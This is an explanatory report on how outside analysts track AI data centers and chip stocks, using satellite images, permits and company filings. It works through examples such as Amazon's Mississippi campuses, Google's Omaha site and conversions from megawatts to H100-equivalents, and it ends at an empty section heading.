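# Open-source tracking of AI data centers and chip stocks

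## What outside trackers of AI computing measure

Open-source tracking of AI computing uses material that anyone can obtain or buy to estimate how much AI computing equipment exists, where it is, who owns it and who runs work on it. The material includes satellite images, building and air-quality permits, company filings and trade records. Analysts call the findings open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software. Research groups, market analysts and reporters do this work because the companies that have the information publish only parts of it. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has given a few running totals. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its computing capacity year by year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI gave its capacity in units of electrical power, so the number of chips has to be estimated.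 Epoch AI is a research institute whose free databases supply many of the public figures on this subject.

### From chip to campus

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia calls its chips GPUs, Google's are TPUs, Amazon's are Trainium and Huawei's are Ascend. A server combines several chips with ordinary processors, memory and network links. A typical server for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds eight. Nvidia's newer NVL72 fills a cabinet, or rack, with 72 chips. It is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and large machines outside the building or on its roof, which satellites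 can photograph, release it into the air.

A data center is a building full of such racks, together with its cooling plant, backup generators and electrical substation. A campus is a site with several of these buildings. Trackers define a single data center differently, so two lists of the world's largest can disagree without either being wrong. Epoch AI doesn't distinguish between a campus and a lone building. It counts one or more nearby buildings as a single AI data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run specialized AI hardware. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has at least six buildings, therefore counts as one data center.

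"Compute" is the field's term for the quantity of computing power. Researchers want to measure it because it is one of the main inputs to AI progress. The compute used to train the most advanced models has grown about fivefold a year. Governments care because the United States restricts which chips China may buy, and because data centers strain electricity grids. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centers of all kinds will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. The same study suggests that satellite images could one day help verify international agreements on AI, and that residents could use them to check whether a company is complying with its permits. Investors care because the sums are large. AI data centers, hardware and networking came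 to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Power and computing capacity

Trackers use electrical power as a stand-in for computing because power leaves traces in permits and on rooftops. IT power is the peak electrical power of the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,500 watts per H100 as an illustrative figure, which covers the chip and its share of the server and network around it. A site with 100,000 of them would then need:

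100,000 chips × 1,500 W = 150 MW of IT power

Total facility power adds cooling, power conversion and lighting. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness. For an early stage of the Abilene site, Epoch AI lists 206 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 gives the total:

206 MW × 1.4 = 288 MW of total facility power

Run the other way, the same relation gives the ratio for a whole group of sites. The 96 data centers in a late-2026 edition of the database had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power:

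19.6 GW ÷ 15.1 GW = a peak PUE of 1.3

Companies usually publish a PUE averaged over the year, which tends to be lower than the peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these sites draw, on average, 60–80% of the power they could. A headline about a "one-gigawatt data center" could therefore refer to IT power, facility power or, less often, actual consumption.

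Computing capacity has its own unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance on 8-bit numbers, the format that AI developers now widely use. An H100 has a rated peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. The same early stage of Abilene had an estimated 5.04 × 10²⁰:

(5.04 × 10²⁰) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 254,700 H100e

H100 equivalents (H100e) let an analyst add up chips from different makers. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. But the figures come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the measure an imperfect proxy for how chips perform in practice.

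Sites can also rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has the most IT power of any in the database, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has less power, at 946 MW, but more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100e compared with New Carlisle's 818,000. That is roughly 1,175 H100e per megawatt in Memphis and 790 in Indiana. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI mainly buys from Nvidia, so converting megawatts into computing capacity without knowing the chips can give an estimate that is off by half.

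### Four questions behind one kind of headline

A published number about AI computing may answer any of these:

- What stands at a particular site?
- How many chips exist in the world?
- Who owns them?
- Who uses them?

Three companies have different roles at the Abilene site, which had 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100e in the late-2026 edition. Crusoe, a data-center developer, is building the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI runs its work on them. A reporter could link the site to any of the three and be right in some sense. In this field, "chip owner" means the company that owns the hardware, whether or not it owns the building, and "chip user" means the company whose work runs on the hardware.

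Outside trackers know more about data centers than about who uses them. Epoch AI estimates IT power for all 96 of the sites it tracks, but names a chip owner for only 86 and a user for 71. Some of those names are guesses, and the database marks them as such. For Google's data center in Omaha, for instance, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user. Contracts between AI developers and the companies that rent computing to them are often secret, and photographs of a data center's roof don't show who uses the computers inside.

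The chip stock, the number of chips in existence, includes chips that nobody has located, and analysts estimate it mostly from what chipmakers earn. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, assuming that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. Tracking individual sites finds much less than the full stock. In December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database estimated that the database had located 46% of all AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

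The gap between the computing a company owns and the computing it uses is widest for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies with very large data-center fleets) own over 70% of the world's AI computing: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, but Google DeepMind used only about 1.6 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, within a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google rents out some of the rest and uses more of it to run search and advertising. Treating Google's total as DeepMind's would therefore overstate DeepMind's computing about threefold. OpenAI owned very little hardware but had the highest median estimate of use, 1.7 million H100e.

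By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share at 15%, but this doesn't contradict the 5% because it covers large known systems located in China at an earlier date. Neither figure measures how much AI computing Chinese developers can use.

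### Who answers which question

Epoch AI runs five databases that together cover all four questions. The data-center database, which opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, is based on satellite images and permits. The older *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) lists over 500 clusters, which are groups of chips that work together as one system, and relies mainly on company and media reports. *AI Chip Sales* estimates the chip stock. *AI Chip Owners* divides that stock among companies and counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out. *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five American developers that Epoch AI believes have the most computing, using disclosures of power capacity and spending where available.

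These databases are partly based on one another. The estimate of xAI's chips comes from the analysis of xAI's data centers, and analysts use the ownership data to help guess which chips a given building contains. Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the ownership data, to avoid circular reasoning. Even so, a match between the chip ownership and data center databases shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

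SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells a much larger site list, the *Datacenter Industry Model*. It covers more than 6,000 facilities, with forecasts to 2032, and draws on property records, permits, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests. The firm advertises that the model also covers ownership and use, including how many megawatts OpenAI and Anthropic devote to training in a given building. That would be far more detailed than any free source, but outsiders can't check the claim because only customers see the data. Epoch AI's free estimates of chip sales aren't fully independent of SemiAnalysis, because Epoch's *Methodology* takes several chip prices from the firm.

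Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) combines three counts. The first is how often research papers mention each type of chip. Nvidia accounts for about 91% of those mentions, though Google's TPUs make up roughly a fifth of the computing capacity sold, so the count reflects academic habits more than the stock of chips. The second is the number of Nvidia chips each company owns or operates, with chips already running listed separately from those still being installed or only announced. It includes about 461,000 Hopper-generation chips in operation. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, so the index covers about one in nine. The third is the gigawatts that AI developers have contracted for. OpenAI had contracted for 26 GW as of July 2026, compared with the 1.9 GW it actually had at the end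 of 2025.

Newsrooms mostly report on individual cases. The New York Times first alerted Epoch AI to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and Business Insider published satellite views of American data-center growth in October 2025. Reporters have also described shipments of smuggled Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars, which the sales and ownership databases cannot track directly.

| Tracker | Question it answers | Main evidence | Access |
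|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data centers | What stands at a site; often also owner and user | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Free |
| Epoch AI, GPU clusters | What stands at a site | Company disclosures, media reports | Free |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | How many chips exist | Chipmakers' revenue, prices, analysts' estimates | Free |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Who owns them | Chip sales, disclosures, analysts' estimates | Free |
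| Epoch AI, chip users | Who uses them | Disclosed power capacity, spending, media reports | Free |
| SemiAnalysis, data-center model | What stands at a site; owner and user | Property records, permits, information requests, satellite images | Paid |
| Air Street Press, Compute Index | Who owns or operates known clusters; what developers have contracted for | Company disclosures, trade press, research papers | Free |
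| Newsroom investigations | Single sites or single smuggling cases | Interviews, documents, satellite images | Mixed; many need a subscription |

Researchers disagree about how much satellite images add. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building, or the power it uses. The Federation of American Scientists study also says that satellites can't see GPUs, but it supports using images to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It found that company announcements didn't match what was there at two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and the other xAI's first Colossus in Memphis.

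Outsiders who monitor methane have worked on a similar problem for longer. Methane is a potent greenhouse gas that escapes from oil and gas equipment, coal mines and landfills. Operators have often reported their emissions by multiplying equipment counts by standard factors, which can miss super-emitters, single sites that release the gas at a very high rate. Satellites can detect the largest plumes. Methane researchers have also tested their instruments in blind trials, where one team releases a known amount of gas and others estimate it, and the UN's alert system, MARS, records who replies to its warnings. Both practices offer a standard for judging the trackers of AI computing. The comparison is inexact because a methane satellite measures the gas itself, whereas an image of a data center shows cooling machines, from which someone has to infer the number of chips. Cloud companies also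 already know how many chips they have, while a gas company may not know about a leak until someone points it out.

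## Finding AI data centers and dating their construction

Before analysts can count a data center's cooling machines they have to find the building, and they rarely do so by scanning satellite images at random. The search normally starts with a piece of text: a news story, a company announcement, a post on social media or an entry in someone else's database. Epoch AI also uses notices from grid operators, because a large data center needs a large new electricity connection. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new loads, many of them large data centers. From there the work goes from coarse evidence to fine:

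1. Find a hint that gives a company and a rough location, such as a county.
2. Search that area in free satellite images for cleared land and large new buildings.
3. Check the candidates in high-resolution images for the equipment that data centers need.
4. Look up permits for the exact address, the owner and the building plans.

Researchers don't always follow this order. When the images show nothing, Epoch AI's staff use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives them a better address to look at. A search for one site can also lead them to others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they found new Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

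### The search in Madison County, Mississippi

Newspapers may give only a vague location, as in the report that led Epoch AI to Amazon's Mississippi sites. In *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* (The New York Times, 2025), Weise and Metz reported that Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for Anthropic, would include facilities in Mississippi, but they named no town. Amazon had already announced in January 2024 that it would spend at least $10 billion on campuses in Madison County, according to *Governor Tate Reeves announces Amazon plans to invest $3 billion in Vicksburg* (Office of Governor Tate Reeves, 2025).

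Epoch AI's researchers looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and saw a wide patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could have been data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana. The identification depended on Amazon reusing its designs, so it would have been harder with a company whose buildings nobody had studied.

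The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) record *Amazon Data Services Inc, Madison Mega Site* gives the owner, the address (1978 Highway 22, Canton) and the date of the first air permit, December 4, 2024. MDEQ keeps the stormwater permits, which name the construction contractors, in a separate record under a different street.

According to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, land clearing began on October 2, 2023, roughly three months before Amazon's announcement and before the state regulator opened its file on January 18, 2024. Analysts could date the clearing only once they knew what Amazon had built there, because satellite images from October 2023 would have shown bare earth in an industrial park. In the Mississippi Free Press' *Amazon's Canton Data Center Promises Prosperity*, the head of the county's development authority later said that a non-disclosure agreement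 with Amazon had kept him from sharing certain details.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A big, pale building with a flat roof could just as well be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- Cooling equipment outside the walls, usually around the building or on its roof. From above it looks like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the fans sometimes appear as dark holes.
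- Backup generators, usually diesel, which look like narrow rectangles lined up in a row beside the building. They have no fans, though their exhaust stacks may be visible.
- A substation, which in the United States is normally an open gray slab with transformers, steel frames and cables on it.

The guide by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), written by a trained imagery analyst, adds some ways to avoid mistakes. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Cooling towers have a few fans several feet across, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones in a grid. Gas turbines for main power are bigger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A neighboring substation may serve a different customer. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and often in China, the substation is inside a building, so an analyst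 looking for the gray slab typical of American substations won't find one.

These features distinguish data centers from warehouses much better than they distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI. Bitcoin mines also have substations, cooling equipment and generators. Analysts therefore usually need written evidence, such as a company statement about chips or a known customer, before they can call a site an AI data center.

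Cooling equipment is also hard to see at some important sites. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At the Indiana site, Weise and Metz found that Amazon pumps in outside air through handlers the size of cargo containers and adds water cooling in hot months. Epoch AI's entry for the Madison County site mentions chillers in its timeline but lists the type of cooling as "unknown." Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less workable as chips draw more power. For now, though, cooling equipment, the most distinctive of the three features, is least useful for identifying the data centers of one of the largest builders.

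### Which images to use

Sentinel-2, a pair of satellites run by the European Space Agency, takes free pictures in which one pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters. The satellites return about every five days, according to *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping Using Earth Observation* (2025). That is enough to see a building but not its equipment. The median building area in a set of 403 very large American data centers was about 20,400 square meters, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026):

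20,400 m² ÷ 100 m² per pixel ≈ 204 pixels

A cooling-tower fan at Google's data center in Omaha is 5.5 meters across, so it is smaller than one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. In a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. The FAS guide recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller for recognizing most equipment. Counting the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels of 30 centimeters or smaller. Analysts later use those counts to estimate power in megawatts.

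| Images | Pixel size | How often | Cost | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | About every 5 days | Free | Land clearing, building outlines, roofs |
| Google Earth | Varies, and often not stated | Irregular | Free | Searching an area, looking back in time |
| Commercial satellites, such as Airbus and Vantor | 30–50 cm for this work | From archives or to order | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Counting chillers, fans and generators |
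| Thermal satellites, such as SatVu's HotSat-2 | Up to 3.5 m | Varies | Paid | Signs that equipment is running |
| Drones and aircraft | Depends on the flight | One flight at a time | Paid | Equipment types, signs of operation |

A recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts tend to follow a site in free images and buy one when the free images show a change. Clouds can obscure the site in both free and paid images. Timing can matter more than detail. The FAS guide points out that an image taken before the roof goes on may show how the builders have laid out the floor for racks, which the roof hides in later images.

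### What permits add, and how they mislead

Air-quality permits are especially useful because diesel generators pollute, so almost every data center needs one. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Permit-to-Construct Conditions* for an Amazon campus in Frederick list the generators building by building, with the model, the rating and the expected installation dates. Building 152, for example, has 26 main generators of 2,750 kilowatts each:

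26 × 2.75 MW = 71.5 MW of backup power for one building

The whole campus has 92 generators of this size, or 253 MW, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application Submitted by Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026). Amazon applied in October 2024, and the permit gives installation dates in 2025 and 2026, so an outsider could learn the rough size of the campus before most of the equipment arrived. Short public notices are less useful. North Carolina's environmental regulator announced that Amazon may run 588 emergency engines at a campus in Hamlet (NC DEQ, 2026), but we can't convert a count of engines into megawatts without their ratings.

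Companies often size their generators to carry the whole site at peak, which makes generator capacity a tempting shortcut to the size of a data center. Madison County shows what can go wrong. State permits allow more than 700 diesel generators at Amazon's two campuses there, with a combined output of close to 2,000 MW, as the Mississippi Free Press reported in early 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI put the IT power of the Canton campus at 284 MW, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* gave 228 MW for the other. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally assumes for Amazon, the two were much smaller than their permits:

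(284 + 228) MW × 1.2 ≈ 614 MW of total facility power

Treating the permitted generators as a measure of the existing sites would overstate them more than threefold. The permits fit the finished campuses far better. Epoch AI projects 683 MW of IT power at Canton and 840 MW at Ridgeland by 2028:

(683 + 840) MW × 1.2 ≈ 1,828 MW of total facility power

That is within about 10% of the generator capacity, but the match is weak confirmation because Epoch AI uses regulatory filings to make its projections. Generator capacity can also understate a site's power use, since some sites have far less backup power than they use at peak. Epoch AI finds this increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

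Permit applications may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, but documents like these go out of date. Weise and Metz reported that Amazon promised 16 buildings for $11 billion at New Carlisle in its tax deal with Indiana officials, but was planning almost twice as many by 2025. A water permit can also be easy to misread. Amazon asked to pump 2.2 million gallons an hour at the same site for 730 days to drain wet ground during construction, which could be mistaken for a request for cooling water.

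A permit can also understate what a company has installed. According to the FAS guide, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. Local governments differ in what they publish, so many sites have no public permit to compare with the photographs.

### Dating each stage

The FAS guide divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment and starts it up. Satellite images can date a change to the period between the last image without it and the first image with it. That period may be a week or two with Sentinel-2 and clear skies, but it can be many months with purchased images.

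Land clearing is the easiest stage to date, and software can do some of it. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, a self-published analysis from 2026, used a standard vegetation index that compares two of Sentinel-2's color bands:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Plants reflect much more near-infrared light than red, so the index falls when bulldozers remove them. Janosov controlled for the season, since fields also lose their green in winter, and detected a break in the index at 19 of the largest American sites. At 14 sites the index fell by at least 0.15. The method should work less well in deserts or on old industrial land, which have little vegetation to lose.

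To date the construction of a building's shell, analysts check images against the builder's claims. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. The FAS guide compared this with a Sentinel-2 image from the day before and found the claim accurate, since the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth were already visible. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. That was 18 days before the press release, so the image alone doesn't disprove the claim, but images from May and June still showed work on the foundation layers, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in late August. The guide concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna's schedule also slipped,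 from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

The date a data center starts operating is the hardest to find because the servers can start without any change on the roof. At the Canton campus in Madison County, workers were still installing generators and chillers on the first five buildings on March 11, 2025. An entry for October 4 confirms that all five had their cooling and generators, but it doesn't confirm that the servers were running. Epoch AI gives June 23 as the date they became operational, reasoning that the roofs had been finished for five months and the generators had been in place since April. This is a sensible guess, but the March and October observations are almost seven months apart.

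Buildings 6 and 7 had finished roofs in June 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to be operational nine months later, in March 2027, because similar Amazon buildings in Indiana took about that long. The five-month delay from the first buildings would give November 2026 instead. For buildings 10 to 12, which were visible only as faint outlines in June 2026, Epoch AI assumed that construction would end in late 2027 and added three months for installing servers. This gives a date of March 15, 2028, but the estimate is far less precise than an exact day suggests.

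Analysts also use parked cars to judge whether a building is operating. In March 2026 Epoch AI judged that two buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site that looked finished were not yet fully operational, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. According to the FAS guide, however, vehicles show only that staff are probably present. Epoch AI dates each construction milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it, so the dates behind its comparisons of how quickly companies build are more likely to be too early than too late.

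Heat is better evidence that a data center is operating. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show which substation units and cooling machines are under load, but the company sells those images, so the claim needs an independent test. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal and video footage from drones for the same purpose.

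Exhaust is another clue when a site burns gas to generate its own power. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) detected pollution linked to Colossus 2 with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures the air over the contiguous United States every hour. The power plant is about 1.5 km from the data center, and each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so the measurement can show that large turbines are running but not which building is using the power. The method would not work for a site that takes all its electricity from the grid.

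### Automated detection

Software that found data centers by itself would remove the need for a first hint. In 2026 the FAS guide still called this "primarily conceptual," because a model would need many training images and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) has since tested part of the task. It used 18,756 sets of free Sentinel images of infrastructure around the world, each covering 600 by 600 meters, to measure how well seven pretrained image models could sort infrastructure into types such as airports, substations and data centers. The test images came from different 200-kilometer blocks than the training images, so the models couldn't score well by memorizing a neighborhood.

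The score for data centers was an F1 of 77.6%, among the best of any type. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "data center" labels that are right, with recall, the share of real data centers that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss about 22% of data centers, and about 22% of its data center labels would be wrong. Many types of power infrastructure scored only 27.5% to 46.2%, which suggests that automated searches for substations would be unreliable in images this coarse.

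Finding an unknown site is much harder than this test. Guthrie and colleagues centered every image on a facility that volunteers had already marked in OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Their categories included no warehouses, factories or empty fields, and they didn't separate AI data centers from others. In a real search, nearly every image would contain no data center. Suppose a model searched 100,000 such squares, an area slightly larger than Maryland, and found eight of the ten data centers there. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the other squares, an analyst would have to pick out the eight real sites from about 1,000 false alarms. Madison County would take up only about 5,300 squares, and the same error rate would produce about 53 false alarms, which one person could check by hand. At that level of accuracy, someone would still have to choose which county to search.

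## Estimating a site's power and computing capacity

Once analysts have found an AI data center, they usually estimate its size from the cooling equipment outside, because chips that use more power produce more heat to remove. Epoch AI estimates the IT power from the cooling equipment, then divides it by the power one chip needs to get the number of chips. It has to assume which chips are in the building, and a wrong assumption can cause a larger error than miscounting a row of fans.

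### From cooling machines to megawatts

Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for visible features that predict how much heat a machine can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, a refrigeration unit that blows heat into the outside air, the predictor is the number of fans. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a separate formula. The model also takes account of the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the whole unit. Two equations then give the power of the site:

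IT power = C × N ÷ k

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

- C is the cooling capacity of one unit, meaning the heat it can remove, in megawatts.
- N is the number of units.
- k is the "cooling overhead," the ratio of the site's cooling capacity to its IT power.

The cooling overhead, k, is greater than 1 because power supplies and lights give off heat too. Epoch AI places cooling capacity between IT power and total facility power, so k should not exceed the peak PUE. A site with 100 MW of cooling capacity and a peak PUE of 1.4 would therefore have between 71 and 100 MW of IT power.

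Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1.2 for sites owned by hyperscalers, unless it has better evidence. It gets 1.4 by roughly averaging 1.44, which the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centers above 30 MW, and 1.35, which SemiAnalysis gives for sites with Nvidia chips. The Uptime Institute's figure is a yearly average, so 1.4 may be slightly low for a peak value. Air-cooled sites usually need a higher value than sites that evaporate water, because air cooling is less efficient.

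A cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. TechSpot attributes this range to fan speed, which a photograph doesn't show. Epoch AI finds smaller errors in practice and estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Analysts also have to identify the type of cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to air-cooled equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an unrealistic 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, so estimates for them depend on other evidence such as permits.

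### Checking the model at Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. It counts seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and reports a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. This capacity measures heat removal, so it must be divided by k to give IT power.

A state air permit offers a check, because it lists how much water the towers circulate: 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers commonly assume that three gallons a minute carry away one "cooling tower ton" of heat, which is 4,396 watts:

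144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, and Epoch AI presents this as an almost exact match. But the permit figure covers two buildings. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft, lists 14 towers, seven at each building. Each tower has two cells, or sections, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute:

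14 towers × 2 cells × 5,160 = 144,480 gallons a minute

Seven towers circulate half of that, 72,240 gallons a minute. The same conversion gives about 106 MW of heat removal, half of what Epoch AI reports for them.

The discrepancy has a few possible explanations. The cooling model may overestimate these towers' capacity by a factor of two. Epoch AI may have calculated 210.5 MW for all 14 towers and then described it as the capacity of one building. Or the usual conversion, which assumes that the water cools by about 10°F in the tower, may not suit this site. If the water cooled by 20°F, seven towers could remove 212 MW. The fact sheet gives the flow of water but not the change in temperature.

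Epoch AI's own numbers fit the second explanation best. Its Omaha entry assigns 79 MW of IT power to each building. If one building had 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, the cooling overhead would be 2.7, far above any plausible peak PUE. For two buildings it would be much more reasonable:

210.5 MW ÷ (2 × 79 MW) ≈ 1.33

That is still above the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so Epoch AI may have used a higher value here or allowed for spare towers.

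The backup generators also suggest the smaller size. The fact sheet lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings, which together can burn fuel at a rate of about 591 MW. They could supply roughly 207 to 236 MW of electricity at the 35–40% efficiency typical of large diesel generators. Two buildings of 79 MW each would need 190 to 221 MW with a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4. Two buildings with 210.5 MW of cooling each would need at least 421 MW. The generators would fall short of that by nearly half, which is a large gap even though generators don't always cover a site's full load.

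The directory's estimate of 79 MW per building looks reasonable, but the published comparison is weaker evidence for the cooling model than it appears. Outsiders could find the problem because Epoch AI links to the permit, which is under a name other than Google's. Data Center Dynamics reported that city documents for Google's site named the applicant as Westwood Solutions, LLC.

Permits can also help estimate future buildings. In July 2026 the state proposed allowing 24 more two-cell towers at the site, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*. At seven towers per building, that would supply three more buildings, with three towers left over. Epoch AI projects five buildings in total, based partly on how much land Google has cleared, so the two sources roughly agree. The notice doesn't include the capacity of the new towers, and Epoch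 AI assumes 79 MW for each new building.

### From megawatts to chips

The chip model converts IT power into a number of chips:

Q = IT power ÷ (P × s × o)

- Q is the number of AI chips.
- P is the rated power of one chip, known as its thermal design power. This is roughly the most it can draw for long periods.
- s is the server overhead: the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. It covers ordinary processors, memory and the network links inside the server.
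- o is the IT overhead: the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the AI servers. It covers network switches and storage outside the servers.

Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and contains Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 Blackwell GPUs. The chip's maximum power is 1,200 watts, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power*. Epoch AI calculates a server overhead of 1.53 from Nvidia's specifications and takes an IT overhead of 1.14 from Nvidia's reference design for a larger cluster:

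1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 2,093 W per chip

100,000,000 W ÷ 2,093 W ≈ 47,800 chips

The building would also need 20 to 40 MW for cooling and other overheads, depending on the peak PUE.

To convert the chips into H100e, an analyst needs their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops for the rack, or 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is the speed with "sparsity," a method that lets the chip skip some of the calculations when enough of the numbers are zero. Most large training runs don't use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 360 petaflops, which Nvidia also gives on the page for its own version of the rack:

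(360 × 10¹⁵) ÷ 72 = 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip

(47,800 × 5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 121,000 H100e

Anyone who forgot to halve the number on the data sheet would report about 242,000 H100e for the same building.

The answer is very different if the building contains H100s. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a server overhead of 1.82 based on Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server:

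700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1,452 W per chip

100,000,000 W ÷ 1,452 W ≈ 68,900 chips

By definition, that is also 68,900 H100e. The building would hold 44% more chips than with GB200 racks, but the GB200 racks would give it about 75% more computing capacity. Nvidia's specifications for the DGX B200, an eight-chip server from the same generation as the GB200, give a third result:

| Hardware in a building with 100 MW of IT power | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
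|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 1,452 W | 68,900 | 1.00 | 68,900 |
| DGX B200 servers | 2,038 W | 49,100 | 2.27 | 112,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 2,093 W | 47,800 | 2.53 | 121,000 |

The overheads have a smaller effect. Epoch AI's values imply that a GB200 rack draws about 132 kilowatts, whereas Nvidia's guide gives about 120. With Nvidia's figure, the same building could power 52,600 chips, or about 133,000 H100e, which is 10% more. For chips from Google, Amazon and other companies, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, which also comes from the Nvidia rack (1.53 × 1.14). Google's servers may well have a different overhead.

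### Which chips are inside

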